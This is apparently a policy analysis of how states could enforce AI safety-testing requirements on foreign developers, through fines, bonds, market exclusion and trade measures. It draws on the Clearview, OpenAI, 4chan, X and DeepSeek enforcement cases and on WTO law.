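A fine based on turnover grows with the developer, so parliament does not have to guess how large AI companies will be in five years. Large companies also fight this kind of fine hardest. Britain's Online Safety Act lets the media regulator, Ofcom, fine websites and apps up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and Meta has gone to court over how Ofcom calculates this. Meta argues that Ofcom wrongly gave itself the power to impose penalties of unprecedented size, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. The ruling was still pending on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*. A could avoid much of this dispute by defining turnover in the statute and leaving the regulator no discretion over it.

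Daily fines suit an ongoing breach, such as a refusal to hand over test results. A already knows about the breach, so p is close to 1, and the fine only has to exceed the roughly $1.4 million D saves each day by not complying. If A can collect half of what it imposes, it needs a daily fine of about $2.7 million. EU competition law allows daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, which for D would be about $5.5 million. Ofcom's daily penalties have been far smaller, and the first one it imposed on the internet forum 4chan stopped at a total of £6,000. Daily fines don't work against a breach that has ended, such as the release of an untested model whose weights are already public.

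A fixed sum per violation is easy to understand and works well for a single act, such as signing a false statement about incidents, but it can be hard to decide what counts as one violation. If D released four untested models, at California's maximum of $1 million per violation it could owe $4 million if each model counted, which is less than 1% of what it saved, or trillions if each customer counted. The same problem arose under an Illinois privacy law that set damages for each violation. In a 2023 case against the hamburger chain White Castle, the state's supreme court held that every scan of a worker's fingerprint counted separately, which the company estimated could have cost it more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the following year.

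An adopting state could reasonably use all of these. It would need the turnover-based fine for the most serious breach, which is releasing a model without the required test.

### Why fines stop at borders

A's jurisdiction to enforce ends at its border, so A can reach a bank account in D's home state only with the help of the courts there. Courts in most countries refuse to collect another state's penalties. In the United States the rule goes back at least to 1825, when Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another".

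The US Supreme Court explained in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) that a judgment is penal if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public, but not if it compensates someone who suffered harm. A hospital in A that won damages from D after a cyberattack might therefore be able to collect them in an American court, while A's regulator could not collect its fine. Most American states have also adopted a uniform law on recognising foreign money judgments, which excludes fines and other penalties.

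Treaties have not filled this gap. A regulator such as Ofcom can turn an unpaid fine into a debt judgment in its own courts and then ask foreign courts to recognise it under the Hague Convention of 2019. But the convention covers only civil and commercial matters, as the law firm Katten points out in *A Byrne Storm Is Brewing*. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, warned that European privacy fines might be unenforceable in the United States and many other countries for the same reason.

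The rule also benefits adopting states, although it can look like a loophole. If courts collected foreign fines automatically, a Dutch court would have to collect one from a Dutch newspaper that had broken a foreign censorship law.

States can agree to make exceptions. Under a 2005 decision, EU countries collect many of each other's fines, including traffic fines. If A, B and C did the same, A could collect from D's data centre in C. That would raise q if D kept its property in only one of the three states, but A still could not collect from property in D's home state.

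### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI is an American company that has copied billions of photographs from the internet, including photographs of Europeans, so that police forces and other customers can identify people by their faces. Greece fined it €20 million in July 2022 for breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. France and Italy fined it too, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in September 2024, as JURIST reported in *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). By April 2025 Clearview had paid none of these fines, which total about €100 million, according to the Greek newsroom Solomon in *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). There is no public sign that it has paid since.

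The regulators had trouble even delivering their decisions. Clearview had never appointed the European representative that the GDPR requires, so the Greek authority sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York. Nobody from the company came to collect it. Italy's regulator tried the same route and got no reply, and the state's lawyers then advised it to hire an American law firm. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had chosen the largest possible fine for its symbolic weight and did not expect to collect it.

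Clearview says it has no offices or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. Whether or not the GDPR applies, Clearview's lack of a European presence explains why the fines failed. It has no European property to seize, so q is zero and a fine ten times larger would make no difference. It also has no European market to lose. D would be in the same position if it used a model only in its home state and sold nothing abroad.

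The Dutch authority has looked into whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face prison if prosecutors took up the case and won. No outcome is public. A threat of arrest matters to executives who want to visit Europe. It is a severe response to a missed safety test, but it would be easier to justify if executives had lied about a serious incident.

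Regulators can collect a fine from a developer that has a European office, though often slowly. European regulators have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, of which about €2.8 billion has been annulled or is still being contested, according to Alliance Risk figures cited by PPC Land. Noyb claims that Ireland, where most American technology companies have their European headquarters, has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has issued against large companies. That figure understates what Ireland will eventually receive, because billions are still under appeal, but a company that pays ten years late can use the money in the meantime.

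### Italy's annulled fine on OpenAI

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no office in the EU, so any member state's privacy authority could act against it. In March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's authority, the Garante, banned the chatbot at the end of that month. In November 2024, after an investigation, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

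On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, more than eight months before the Garante imposed the fine. The court held that responsibility for a case can move to another authority until a final decision is reached, so the Garante should have sent the case to Dublin. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

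The Garante had kept the breaches that were already over, such as the failure to report the data leak, and sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court rejected that distinction, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. The court's approach has some merit, since a single cut-off date is easy to apply and the other European authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

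Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, argue that the judgment leaves a gap. The Irish authority gets its powers from OpenAI's base in Ireland, which did not exist when the data leak happened. If Italy has lost the power to punish the leak and Ireland never had it, no authority can punish it. They also point out that a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no European base, and that DeepSeek could stop all the investigations by opening a base a month before the first fine. Other courts may not follow the judgment, because it came from one judge at first instance and the Garante had the option of appealing to Italy's supreme court.

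The same trick would not work under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because the Commission alone enforces them wherever in the Union a developer has its office. It could work against A, B and C if their treaty let D choose which of them supervises it. The treaty should keep the case with the state that was responsible for D on the date of the breach, even if D later moves.

The Garante's ban had worked much faster than its fine. OpenAI made changes the Garante had ordered, and Italians could use ChatGPT again within about a month. Three years later, Italy had gained nothing from the fine.

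### Ofcom's fines on 4chan and other websites

In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan, an American forum with anonymous users and few rules, for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither, and Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October, plus daily penalties that added up to £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £450,000 for having no age checks on pornography and £70,000 for two other breaches, with further daily penalties of up to £800 if 4chan did not comply by 2 April, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*. 4chan has refused to pay, and its lawyer, Preston Byrne, answered another request from Ofcom in July with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

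4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had also sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated their constitutional rights. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. As Curcio (2026) explains in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits. The judge found that the exception for commercial activity did not apply because Ofcom was acting as a regulator. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

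The decision helps A in one way, because D probably could not sue A's regulator in the United States under present law. But the judge also noted the obstacles Ofcom would face if it tried to collect. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they may refuse to enforce a penal judgment even if it does not. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats these remarks as conclusive. He is a partisan source, and the remarks do not bind other judges, but they follow settled law. A fine for skipping a safety test would raise fewer free-speech problems than a fine over what a website publishes, but the rule on penal judgments would apply to both.

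Companies other than 4chan have also failed to pay. In October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of parliament that only two of the 11 companies it had fined under the Act had paid, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. She conceded that if foreign courts obstructed collection, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money.

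She also argued that payment was the wrong test, and the figures give her some support. Of the nine companies that had not paid, two had introduced age checks, four had blocked British users, and three had done neither. In LBC's *Ofcom 'chasing down' unpaid social media fines*, she said nine of the 11 fined companies had either added protections or left Britain. All four pornography companies in another round of fines, totalling £875,000, have blocked British users, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*.

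The formula would not have predicted this, because a company that expects to pay almost nothing should ignore the rules and keep its British customers. One likely explanation is that the companies saw the fine as a first step, since Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a website, or internet providers to block it. Some companies may also have earned so little in Britain that leaving was cheaper than adding age checks.

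Either way, Ofcom can count it as a success when a pornography website blocks Britain, because the site no longer reaches most British children. An AI regulator gains less when a developer leaves, because D's agents could still break into a hospital's computers in A.

Ofcom also wants to tie payment of fines more directly to market access. At present it cannot get a court order for an unpaid fine alone if the company has since complied or blocked British users. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, asked for that power in a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). A company that wanted to return to Britain would then have to pay first. A could put D in the same position by making payment of old fines a condition of selling new models.

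### How Brazil collected from X

Brazil's Supreme Court collected its fines on the social network X within weeks. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to remove accounts he accused of spreading misinformation. X refused and also failed to name a legal representative in Brazil. On 30 August 2024, Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil, its biggest market in Latin America (Sahmkow, 2024, *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X after platform complies*).

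He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, a satellite internet company. Elon Musk owned X and 40% of SpaceX, Starlink's parent company. In mid-September the court took 18.35 million reais ($3.3 million) from the frozen accounts, which covered everything X then owed, according to Reuters' *Brazil top court lifts Starlink, X bank account freeze* (2024). About 7.2 million reais came from X and almost 11 million from Starlink, according to Webjosh's *Brazil top court unfreezes bank accounts of X, Starlink after $3m transfer*.

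Moraes then unfroze the bank accounts but kept the ban because X still had no representative and had not removed the user accounts, according to Silicon UK's *Brazil Unfreezes Starlink, X Bank Accounts After Funds Transfer*. Over the next few weeks, X gave in on both points. By then the prosecutor general put its fines at $5.2 million and saw no reason to continue the suspension, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). The court made X wait a few more days because the company had paid 28.6 million reais into the wrong bank account, JURIST reported in *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account to lift X* (2024). X returned on 8 October after a 39-day ban, according to PPC Land's *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts 39-day ban on X after compliance*.

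Brazil collected its money through the freeze, but X kept disobeying the court afterwards. On 19 September Moraes added a fine of 5 million reais a day because X had got around the block. X then faced both the block and the new fines, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its decision to comply. The method also had diplomatic consequences, as the United States imposed sanctions on Moraes the following year.

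Taking Starlink's money was the most questionable part. Starlink had not broken the orders, and investors other than Musk owned 60% of its parent company. Those investors therefore bore about 6.6 million reais of X's fines, although they had no say in how Musk ran X.

### Making a fine collectable

A **local representative** solves the problem that the Greek consulate had, because A's regulator always has someone to receive its decisions. But the representative may be a small law office that holds none of D's money. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, lets regulators hold the representative itself liable. A law office that might have to pay a share of a $1.2 billion fine would refuse the job or ask D for a deposit. The state might also pressure a person who has no control over the developer. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 after claiming that Moraes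 had threatened to arrest its representative. A should use the representative to communicate with D and should collect the fine by other means.

**Affiliate liability** lets A collect D's fine from another company in D's group. It is fairest when the affiliate earns money from the product in question. The EU's highest court took roughly this view in *Sumal* (2021), a case about a truck makers' cartel. It held that a person harmed by a parent company's breach could sue a subsidiary if the two formed one economic unit and the subsidiary's business was connected to the breach. D's sales subsidiary in A would meet that test, but a satellite company that shared only a large investor with D would not. However, D can leave little to collect by moving its subsidiary's profits home every month.

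**Frozen payments** avoid that problem. A court in A could order D's customers there to pay their bills into a blocked account until it holds enough to cover the fine. Those customers pay D about $333 million a month, so the account would cover A's $600 million share of the joint fine in less than two months. The customers would lose nothing because they already owe the money. However, D could stop serving them, and the threat of a freeze may lead it to do so before A acts. Freezing payments also would not work against a developer that gives its model away, because its users owe it nothing.

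A **bond** is better because A has the money before the breach. D would deposit cash or a bank's guarantee, and A could draw on it once an independent court had confirmed the fine. D could no longer escape the fine by closing its office or leaving the market after being caught. Long appeals would also matter less, since the money would still be available afterwards.

The bond can be smaller than the fine. With p at 0.5, A, B and C have to collect an average of $1 billion of the $1.2 billion fine for complying to be cheaper. If they could collect half of whatever the bond did not cover, a joint bond of $0.8 billion would be enough, because they would also collect $0.2 billion of the remaining $0.4 billion. If a bank charged D 1% a year for the guarantee, D would pay $8 million a year, which is little compared with the $0.5 billion cost of complying.

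American customs already requires most commercial importers to post a bond, so that the government can collect duties even if the importer disappears. For AI, the main danger is that a flat amount would keep out small developers that could never owe so large a fine, so the bond should rise with turnover. To avoid a complaint of discrimination, A should require a bond from every frontier developer without enough property in A to cover a fine, including those based in A. A bond still works only if D wants to sell in the adopting states. Clearview would have declined to post one, and D would do the same unless A was prepared to keep it out of the market.

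## Excluding non-compliant developers from the market

State A can ban developer D from its market without help from a foreign court, because A's officials can order customers, app stores and internet providers on its own territory to stop buying, offering or carrying D's products. D's penalty is the $1.6 billion in annual profit it loses in A, so A has nothing to collect abroad.

Unlike a fine, a ban also keeps a model from most of A's residents until somebody has tested it, though it does not stop attacks from abroad.

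### Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure from the developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission can tell the developer to meet its basic duties, such as keeping documentation and appointing a representative; to reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about severe harm across the Union; or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the model away from customers who already have it.

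The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of one of the most capable models then offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Most disputes will probably end this way, because it lets both sides avoid a ban.

Stan described the EU's new powers as including the power to block market access, but under Article 93 the Commission can direct measures only at the developer, not at app stores or internet providers. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine, which the Commission then has to collect. The drafting also leaves a gap, because the first kind of measure covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54 but not the duties on severe risks in Article 55. If D skipped its safety tests, the Commission would have to either evaluate the model itself before ordering D to reduce the risk or go straight to restricting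 the model.

The EU's general product safety rules go further. Under a 2019 regulation, national authorities can require internet companies to restrict access to a website that offers a product posing a serious risk, if nothing else works. Those rules cover AI systems, such as D's chatbot, but not the model behind it. An adopting state should give its regulator the same power over models, perhaps with a court's approval.

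### Procurement bans, app stores and network blocks

A government can most easily ban its own purchases from D, because doing so requires no power over D. Suppose public bodies account for a tenth of D's sales in the three adopting states. Losing those sales would cost D about $320 million a year in profit, which is less than the $0.5 billion it would spend on complying. The ban would cost D more if the governments extended it to their contractors, since a defence company will not want to run one set of software for the army and another for everyone else.

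App stores are a convenient place to act because Apple and Google run the two largest and have offices in most countries. But removing an app stops only new downloads to phones. D's website still works, and so does the API its business customers use to reach the model.

A network block, in which internet providers in A refuse to connect customers to D's addresses, covers the website and the API too. Many individuals will get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. Few businesses will, because a bank, for example, can't easily run its customer service through a VPN or explain to its auditors why it pays a banned supplier. A block would therefore take away most of D's revenue in A, but a determined criminal could still use the model.

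### What the measures against DeepSeek stopped

Regulators in three countries have tried to restrict DeepSeek's chatbot. Their complaints were about privacy, so the cases don't test the enforcement of a safety standard, but they show how much each method of restriction stops.

On 28 January 2025, Italy's privacy authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. ANSA's *Privacy authority opens probe into DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* explains that the website was still reachable from Italy, and according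 to Romano, people who had already registered could still use the service. Because DeepSeek had removed the app before the order, the order had little visible effect.

A year later DeepSeek was negotiating with a different Italian authority, the competition regulator AGCM, which had accused it of not warning users that the chatbot can produce false information. DeepSeek agreed to make a version of the chatbot for Italy, its first for any single country, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). It also agreed to display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and to invest in reducing errors, as AGCM (2026) announced in April. DeepSeek had claimed not to operate in Italy, but it evidently thought the Italian market worth some effort. However, a warning costs very little, and DeepSeek might have refused an expensive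 safety test.

In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed to suspend downloads while it worked with the privacy regulator, and its app was removed from app stores on 15 February 2025. About 1.2 million South Koreans had used it on their phones during one week in January. Existing users could keep using the app, and DeepSeek remained available on computers, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). An official said that "blocking is not easy" because of how the internet works (The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*).

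Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy and let users refuse to have their data sent abroad or used for training. The regulator had also told DeepSeek to delete questions it had passed to a company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent, but could not yet confirm the deletion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The suspension was the most successful of the three measures, changing the product within about ten weeks, although the regulator could verify only the changes visible from outside.

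Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, decided against fining DeepSeek because she could not have enforced a fine in China, according to a Bloomberg story in The Spokesman-Review. In May 2025 she asked the company to make its data transfers lawful, end them or remove its app in Germany. When it did not comply, she notified Apple and Google on 27 June that the app was illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Both companies refused to remove it, according to her annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. She planned to file a complaint against the refusals.

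The legal scholar Theodore Christakis had warned that a notice under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act was the wrong tool. It only informs a platform of an alleged breach, whereas an order under Article 9 is binding and a court can review it, according to a summary of his argument in Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*. He also doubted that DeepSeek had made a "transfer" in the legal sense, because it collected the data directly from its users. Apple and Google would have had to judge that question themselves. He would use binding orders only as a last resort, against companies that have no European base and refuse to cooperate. An AI regulator should follow his advice and make the decision itself, since a platform lacks the expertise and authority to judge whether a developer's safety tests are adequate.

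| Country | Measure | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order to stop processing Italian users' data | New downloads, which DeepSeek had already ended | Use by people with accounts |
| South Korea | Suspension agreed with the regulator | New downloads, for about ten weeks | Installed apps and use on computers |
| Germany | Notice to Apple and Google | Nothing, as both refused | Downloads and use |

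### Certifying states instead of developers

The measures described so far deal with one developer at a time. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose excluding whole states. An International AI Organization would certify a state if its laws meet a common standard and its officials can enforce them. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state.

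The standard would specify what states should regulate. As one possibility, the paper suggests that every member license the development and release of models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 arithmetic operations (a tenth of the AI Act's threshold), the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to refuse service to unlicensed developers. Like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, the organisation would review a country's statutes and also check whether its rules work in practice.

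Members could also stop exporting advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states. Both restrictions could be a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own certificate. Sanctions usually depend on each government choosing to act, and most would prefer to let others bear the cost. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply unless governments agreed to lift them. Trager and colleagues concede that a scheme this strict would be harder to start, and that if one large market left, others might follow.

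If the organisation certifies states, each state's own regulator inspects its developers, so international staff see few trade secrets and countries with leading laboratories have less reason to fear spying. A small state without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. The paper also suggests reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, and starting with a small group of states if a global agreement takes too long.

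The disadvantage is that a careful developer suffers for its government's decisions. If the United States stayed uncertified, the ban would cover every American developer, however well it tested its models. D would have a reason to lobby its government, but no way to keep its customers by complying on its own. The paper considers letting states accept direct monitoring of their companies as a condition of trade, but raises the concern that this would be controversial as an extraterritorial use of law and would make certification less attractive. The second concern has some force. But without a route for individual developers, the adopting states would have to give up most of the world's best models at once, which they probably wouldn't do.

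### Tracing AI in a supply chain

To enforce an import ban, customs officers must be able to tell which goods contain uncertified AI. Trager and colleagues point to chain-of-custody auditing, in which auditors document every step from source to shop, as they do for timber certified by the Forest Stewardship Council. For digital goods, Trager and colleagues suggest marking files so that a buyer can check each file's origin and whether anyone has altered it.

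Whether this works depends on how the product uses the model. If D sells the model itself, A can read the name on the contract. If a company in a third country sells A an app that sends questions to D's servers, an auditor can find the connection in the app's code, its network traffic or the company's bills. Detection is hard when D's model only helped to make the product, such as a car whose engineers used the model to write the braking software. The finished code carries no reliable sign of who or what wrote it, and a mark on a file disappears when somebody retypes the contents. Another developer could also train its own model on the answers from D's model and sell the result under its own name.

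For such products, A would have to rely on signed declarations from importers and punish false ones, but even an honest importer may not know which AI its suppliers' programmers used. Banning every product made with the help of uncertified AI would also do little for safety, since the braking software is dangerous only if it is faulty, and A can test the car. A sensible ban would therefore cover only D's models and products that run on them.

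### Aviation, ports and the ozone treaty

Trager and colleagues base their proposal partly on aviation and shipping. They note that annual airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved greatly over that period, so the figures show only that the regime did not prevent safe growth. In 2022, 76% of countries complied with FATF recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but countries can change a law to pass an assessment more easily than they can reduce money laundering.

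The paper also cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to work. This somewhat overstates the finding. The study found that treaties about trade and finance tended to achieve their aims, but a safety treaty with a trade ban attached is a different kind of treaty. In other fields, the study found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to help.

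#### Aviation safety lists

The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a foreign country's aviation regulator meets International Civil Aviation Organization standards. If the regulator fails, that country's airlines cannot start new services to the United States, though they can usually keep their existing ones. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, which can include every airline that a country's regulator oversees.

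These lists have pushed governments to repair weak regulators. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015, after India had hired more inspectors. Mexico was downgraded in May 2021 and regained its rating in September 2023. Both countries had airlines that wanted to expand in the American market. The Democratic Republic of Congo, whose airlines have much less to gain in Europe, has been on the EU list since the list began. Passengers and partner airlines also avoid airlines from countries with a bad rating, so the ban was not the only pressure on India and Mexico.

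Nearly every state had joined ICAO long before the lists existed, because its airlines could not fly abroad without other states' recognition. The lists therefore do not explain why states adopted the standards. D's home state, by contrast, has not accepted the AI standard, and its developers can reach customers abroad without anyone's permission.

#### Port inspections

Shipping is a closer parallel because some of its treaties expressly cover ships from states that have not joined. Under the "no more favourable treatment" rule, a port state applies the treaty's requirements to those ships as well. Inspectors board the ship, check its papers and equipment, and can detain it until the owner has repaired any serious fault. An owner therefore gains little by registering a ship in a state that has not joined.

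The United States has not ratified the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which covers seafarers' working conditions. But American ships call at ports in countries that have, so the US Coast Guard offers voluntary inspections and certificates that owners can show to foreign inspectors. The threat of detention in those ports got ships to comply even though their government had not adopted the treaty. The same outcome in AI would serve adopting states well. A federal agency might certify developers for export while the US government continued to oppose global rules.

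It is harder to say how many states ratified because of the inspections. Large shipping registers such as Liberia and Panama ratified the labour convention early, partly to spare their customers delays in port. But insurers and cargo owners also demand safe ships, and registers compete on reputation. The rule also works best once a treaty is in force. Before then, home states can fight the treaty, as the United States did over shipping emissions in 2025. AI regulators face a further difficulty because a model doesn't enter a port where they can inspect it. A can inspect D's model only if D gives it access, so access has to be a condition of selling.

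#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990 its members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members, and later they banned exports to non-members and imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members could exempt a non-member from the bans if they found that it complied fully with the controls and had reported its data. This was an early form of equivalence decision.

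The treaty also called on members to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 members decided that such a ban was not feasible. This is a discouraging precedent for tracing AI in a car's software, which may be harder because a solvent might leave a residue.

Every state has since joined the Montreal Protocol, and the economist Scott Barrett has argued that its trade ban was central to this. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to sell, until staying out cost more than complying. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and refrigerators, fits his account well. China and India fit it less well, because both joined after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that paid developing countries' costs. The United States, then the largest producer of the restricted chemicals, didn't need the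 threat of a trade ban, because it expected the treaty to prevent many cases of skin cancer at home and its chemical companies were developing substitutes.

The bans therefore worked best on middle-sized states with a lot of trade to lose. No ban in the three cases led the dominant producer to adopt a standard it opposed, which is what A, B and C would be trying to do with the United States.

### When exclusion is worse than complying

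D is easier to influence than its government, because D compares only its own costs. The calculation is the same as for fines, with lost profit in place of the fine. Suppose D thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the states requiring the tests will exclude it for a year if it ignores the requirement.

| States that threaten exclusion | Profit at risk | Expected loss | Chance of exclusion at which complying becomes cheaper |
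|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | $3.20bn | $1.60bn | 16% |
| A alone | $1.60bn | $0.80bn | 31% |
| B alone | $0.96bn | $0.48bn | 52% |
| C alone | $0.64bn | $0.32bn | 78% |

Compliance would cost D $0.5 billion. A can get D to comply by acting alone, but B alone would fall just short, and C well short. B and C could succeed together without A, because D's expected losses from exclusion by both total $0.8 billion. If A acts alone, B and C get a tested model without risking anything, so A has good reason to ask them to share the burden.

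The length of the exclusion also matters. If the states readmit D as soon as it complies, D may prefer to wait until they catch it. Suppose D could then run the missing tests in three months. Losing all three markets for that time would cost it $0.8 billion. At a 0.5 chance of being caught, the expected loss is $0.4 billion, less than D saves in a year by not complying. For the expected loss to match those savings, the three states would need to exclude D for almost four months. If A acted alone, it would need to exclude D for seven and a half months.

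A better solution is to keep each new model off the market until D has shown that it passed the tests. D then can't earn anything from an untested model while officials look for the breach, and the chance of exclusion is close to 1. With exclusion that likely, even C acting alone could get D to comply, though only just.

### What exclusion costs the excluding state

D will believe the threat only if A can tolerate the cost of carrying it out. A's residents pay D $4 billion a year and presumably value the service at more than that. Suppose they would pay up to $6 billion, which means they gain $2 billion a year from having D in the market. Excluding D would cost them $0.5 billion a year if rival models could replace three-quarters of that gain, and $1.5 billion if rivals could replace only a quarter.

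A has to weigh this against the harm it avoids. If its experts think exclusion would prevent a 2% yearly chance of a disaster costing $50 billion, the benefit is $1 billion a year. Excluding D then makes sense only when there are good substitutes. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, and A should count only harm that comes from use inside its borders. A may also gain if exclusion makes other developers take it seriously. But its hospitals and banks might lose the model that is best at finding flaws in their software, which would make them less safe.

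The main reason to exclude developers one at a time is to leave their customers with substitutes. If D alone breaks the rules, its customers can move to a competitor, but if A bans every developer from D's home state, most of the competitors leave too. A state can also prepare by requiring important public services to keep a second supplier, which would be prudent anyway after the American order that cut off Dutch users in June.

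A could also copy the FAA and ban only new models, letting customers keep the ones they already use. This would harm A very little at first. D would also lose little at first, but its older models would soon fall behind those of its rivals, and its customers would have time to switch. The threat is therefore credible from the start and becomes more serious with every release that D misses. If an existing model is itself dangerous, however, A would have to remove it at once, even if doing so harmed A.

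### Whether trade law allows the ban

D's home state may challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). D mainly sells services, so the main treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The treaty, signed in 1994, does not mention AI, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that its application to AI is debatable. WTO judges have generally read old commitments to cover new technology. In a 2009 case against China, they held that a commitment on distributing sound recordings covered internet distribution. Many governments have made commitments on computer services, which would probably cover a chatbot or an API.

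A state would then have to treat services from all WTO members alike, whatever it has promised about a sector, unless it has listed an exemption. In sectors it has promised to open, it must also give foreign suppliers the same treatment as its own and may not impose quotas. In 2005, WTO judges ruled that a complete US ban on online gambling was a quota of zero. A rule that every developer must pass a test is easier to defend than a ban on all AI from uncertified states, because the test regulates the quality of services rather than the quantity, while the ban treats identical services differently according to where they come from. Government purchasing is mostly outside these rules, though a separate agreement covers it among members that include the EU and the United States but not China.

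#### The public-order and security exceptions

A state that has broken one of these duties can still rely on an exception. The GATS allows measures necessary to protect human life or health or to maintain public order. The public order exception requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The treaty on goods has similar exceptions for public morals and for life and health. According to Trager and colleagues, judges consider how important the measure's aim is, how much the measure contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

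According to the paper, AI controls should pass if they reduce risk effectively and follow an agreed international standard. That seems right for a ban on an untested model. It is too optimistic for a ban on a whole state, because the state imposing the ban could instead test the developers that are willing. A ban on goods that AI merely helped to design would be even less likely to pass, since it would restrict a lot of trade for little gain in safety.

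There is also an exception for a state's "essential security interests". Trager and colleagues stress that it covers action a state itself considers necessary, but the text limits this to situations such as war or another emergency in international relations. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that judges may check whether such an emergency exists, and a developer's skipping a safety test would not qualify. The United States insists that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies, so it would be poorly placed to object if A relied on it, but other members would object.

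#### Shrimp, seals and conduct abroad

D's tests take place in its home state, so A also has to justify a rule about conduct abroad. The best-known precedent is *US–Shrimp*. American law banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from their nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim, noting that the turtles migrate through American waters. But it found the ban discriminatory because the United States had demanded essentially its own programme from everyone and negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. The United States had also given some countries three years to adapt and others four months, and had refused shrimp from countries it had not certified, even if they were caught with the right devices.

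The United States then accepted comparably effective programmes, let in shrimp from boats that used the devices, and tried in good faith to negotiate a treaty. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban, although the talks had not produced an agreement. A could do the same by accepting tests that work as well as its own, admitting a developer that passes them even if its home state has no testing law, and offering that state talks before the ban begins.

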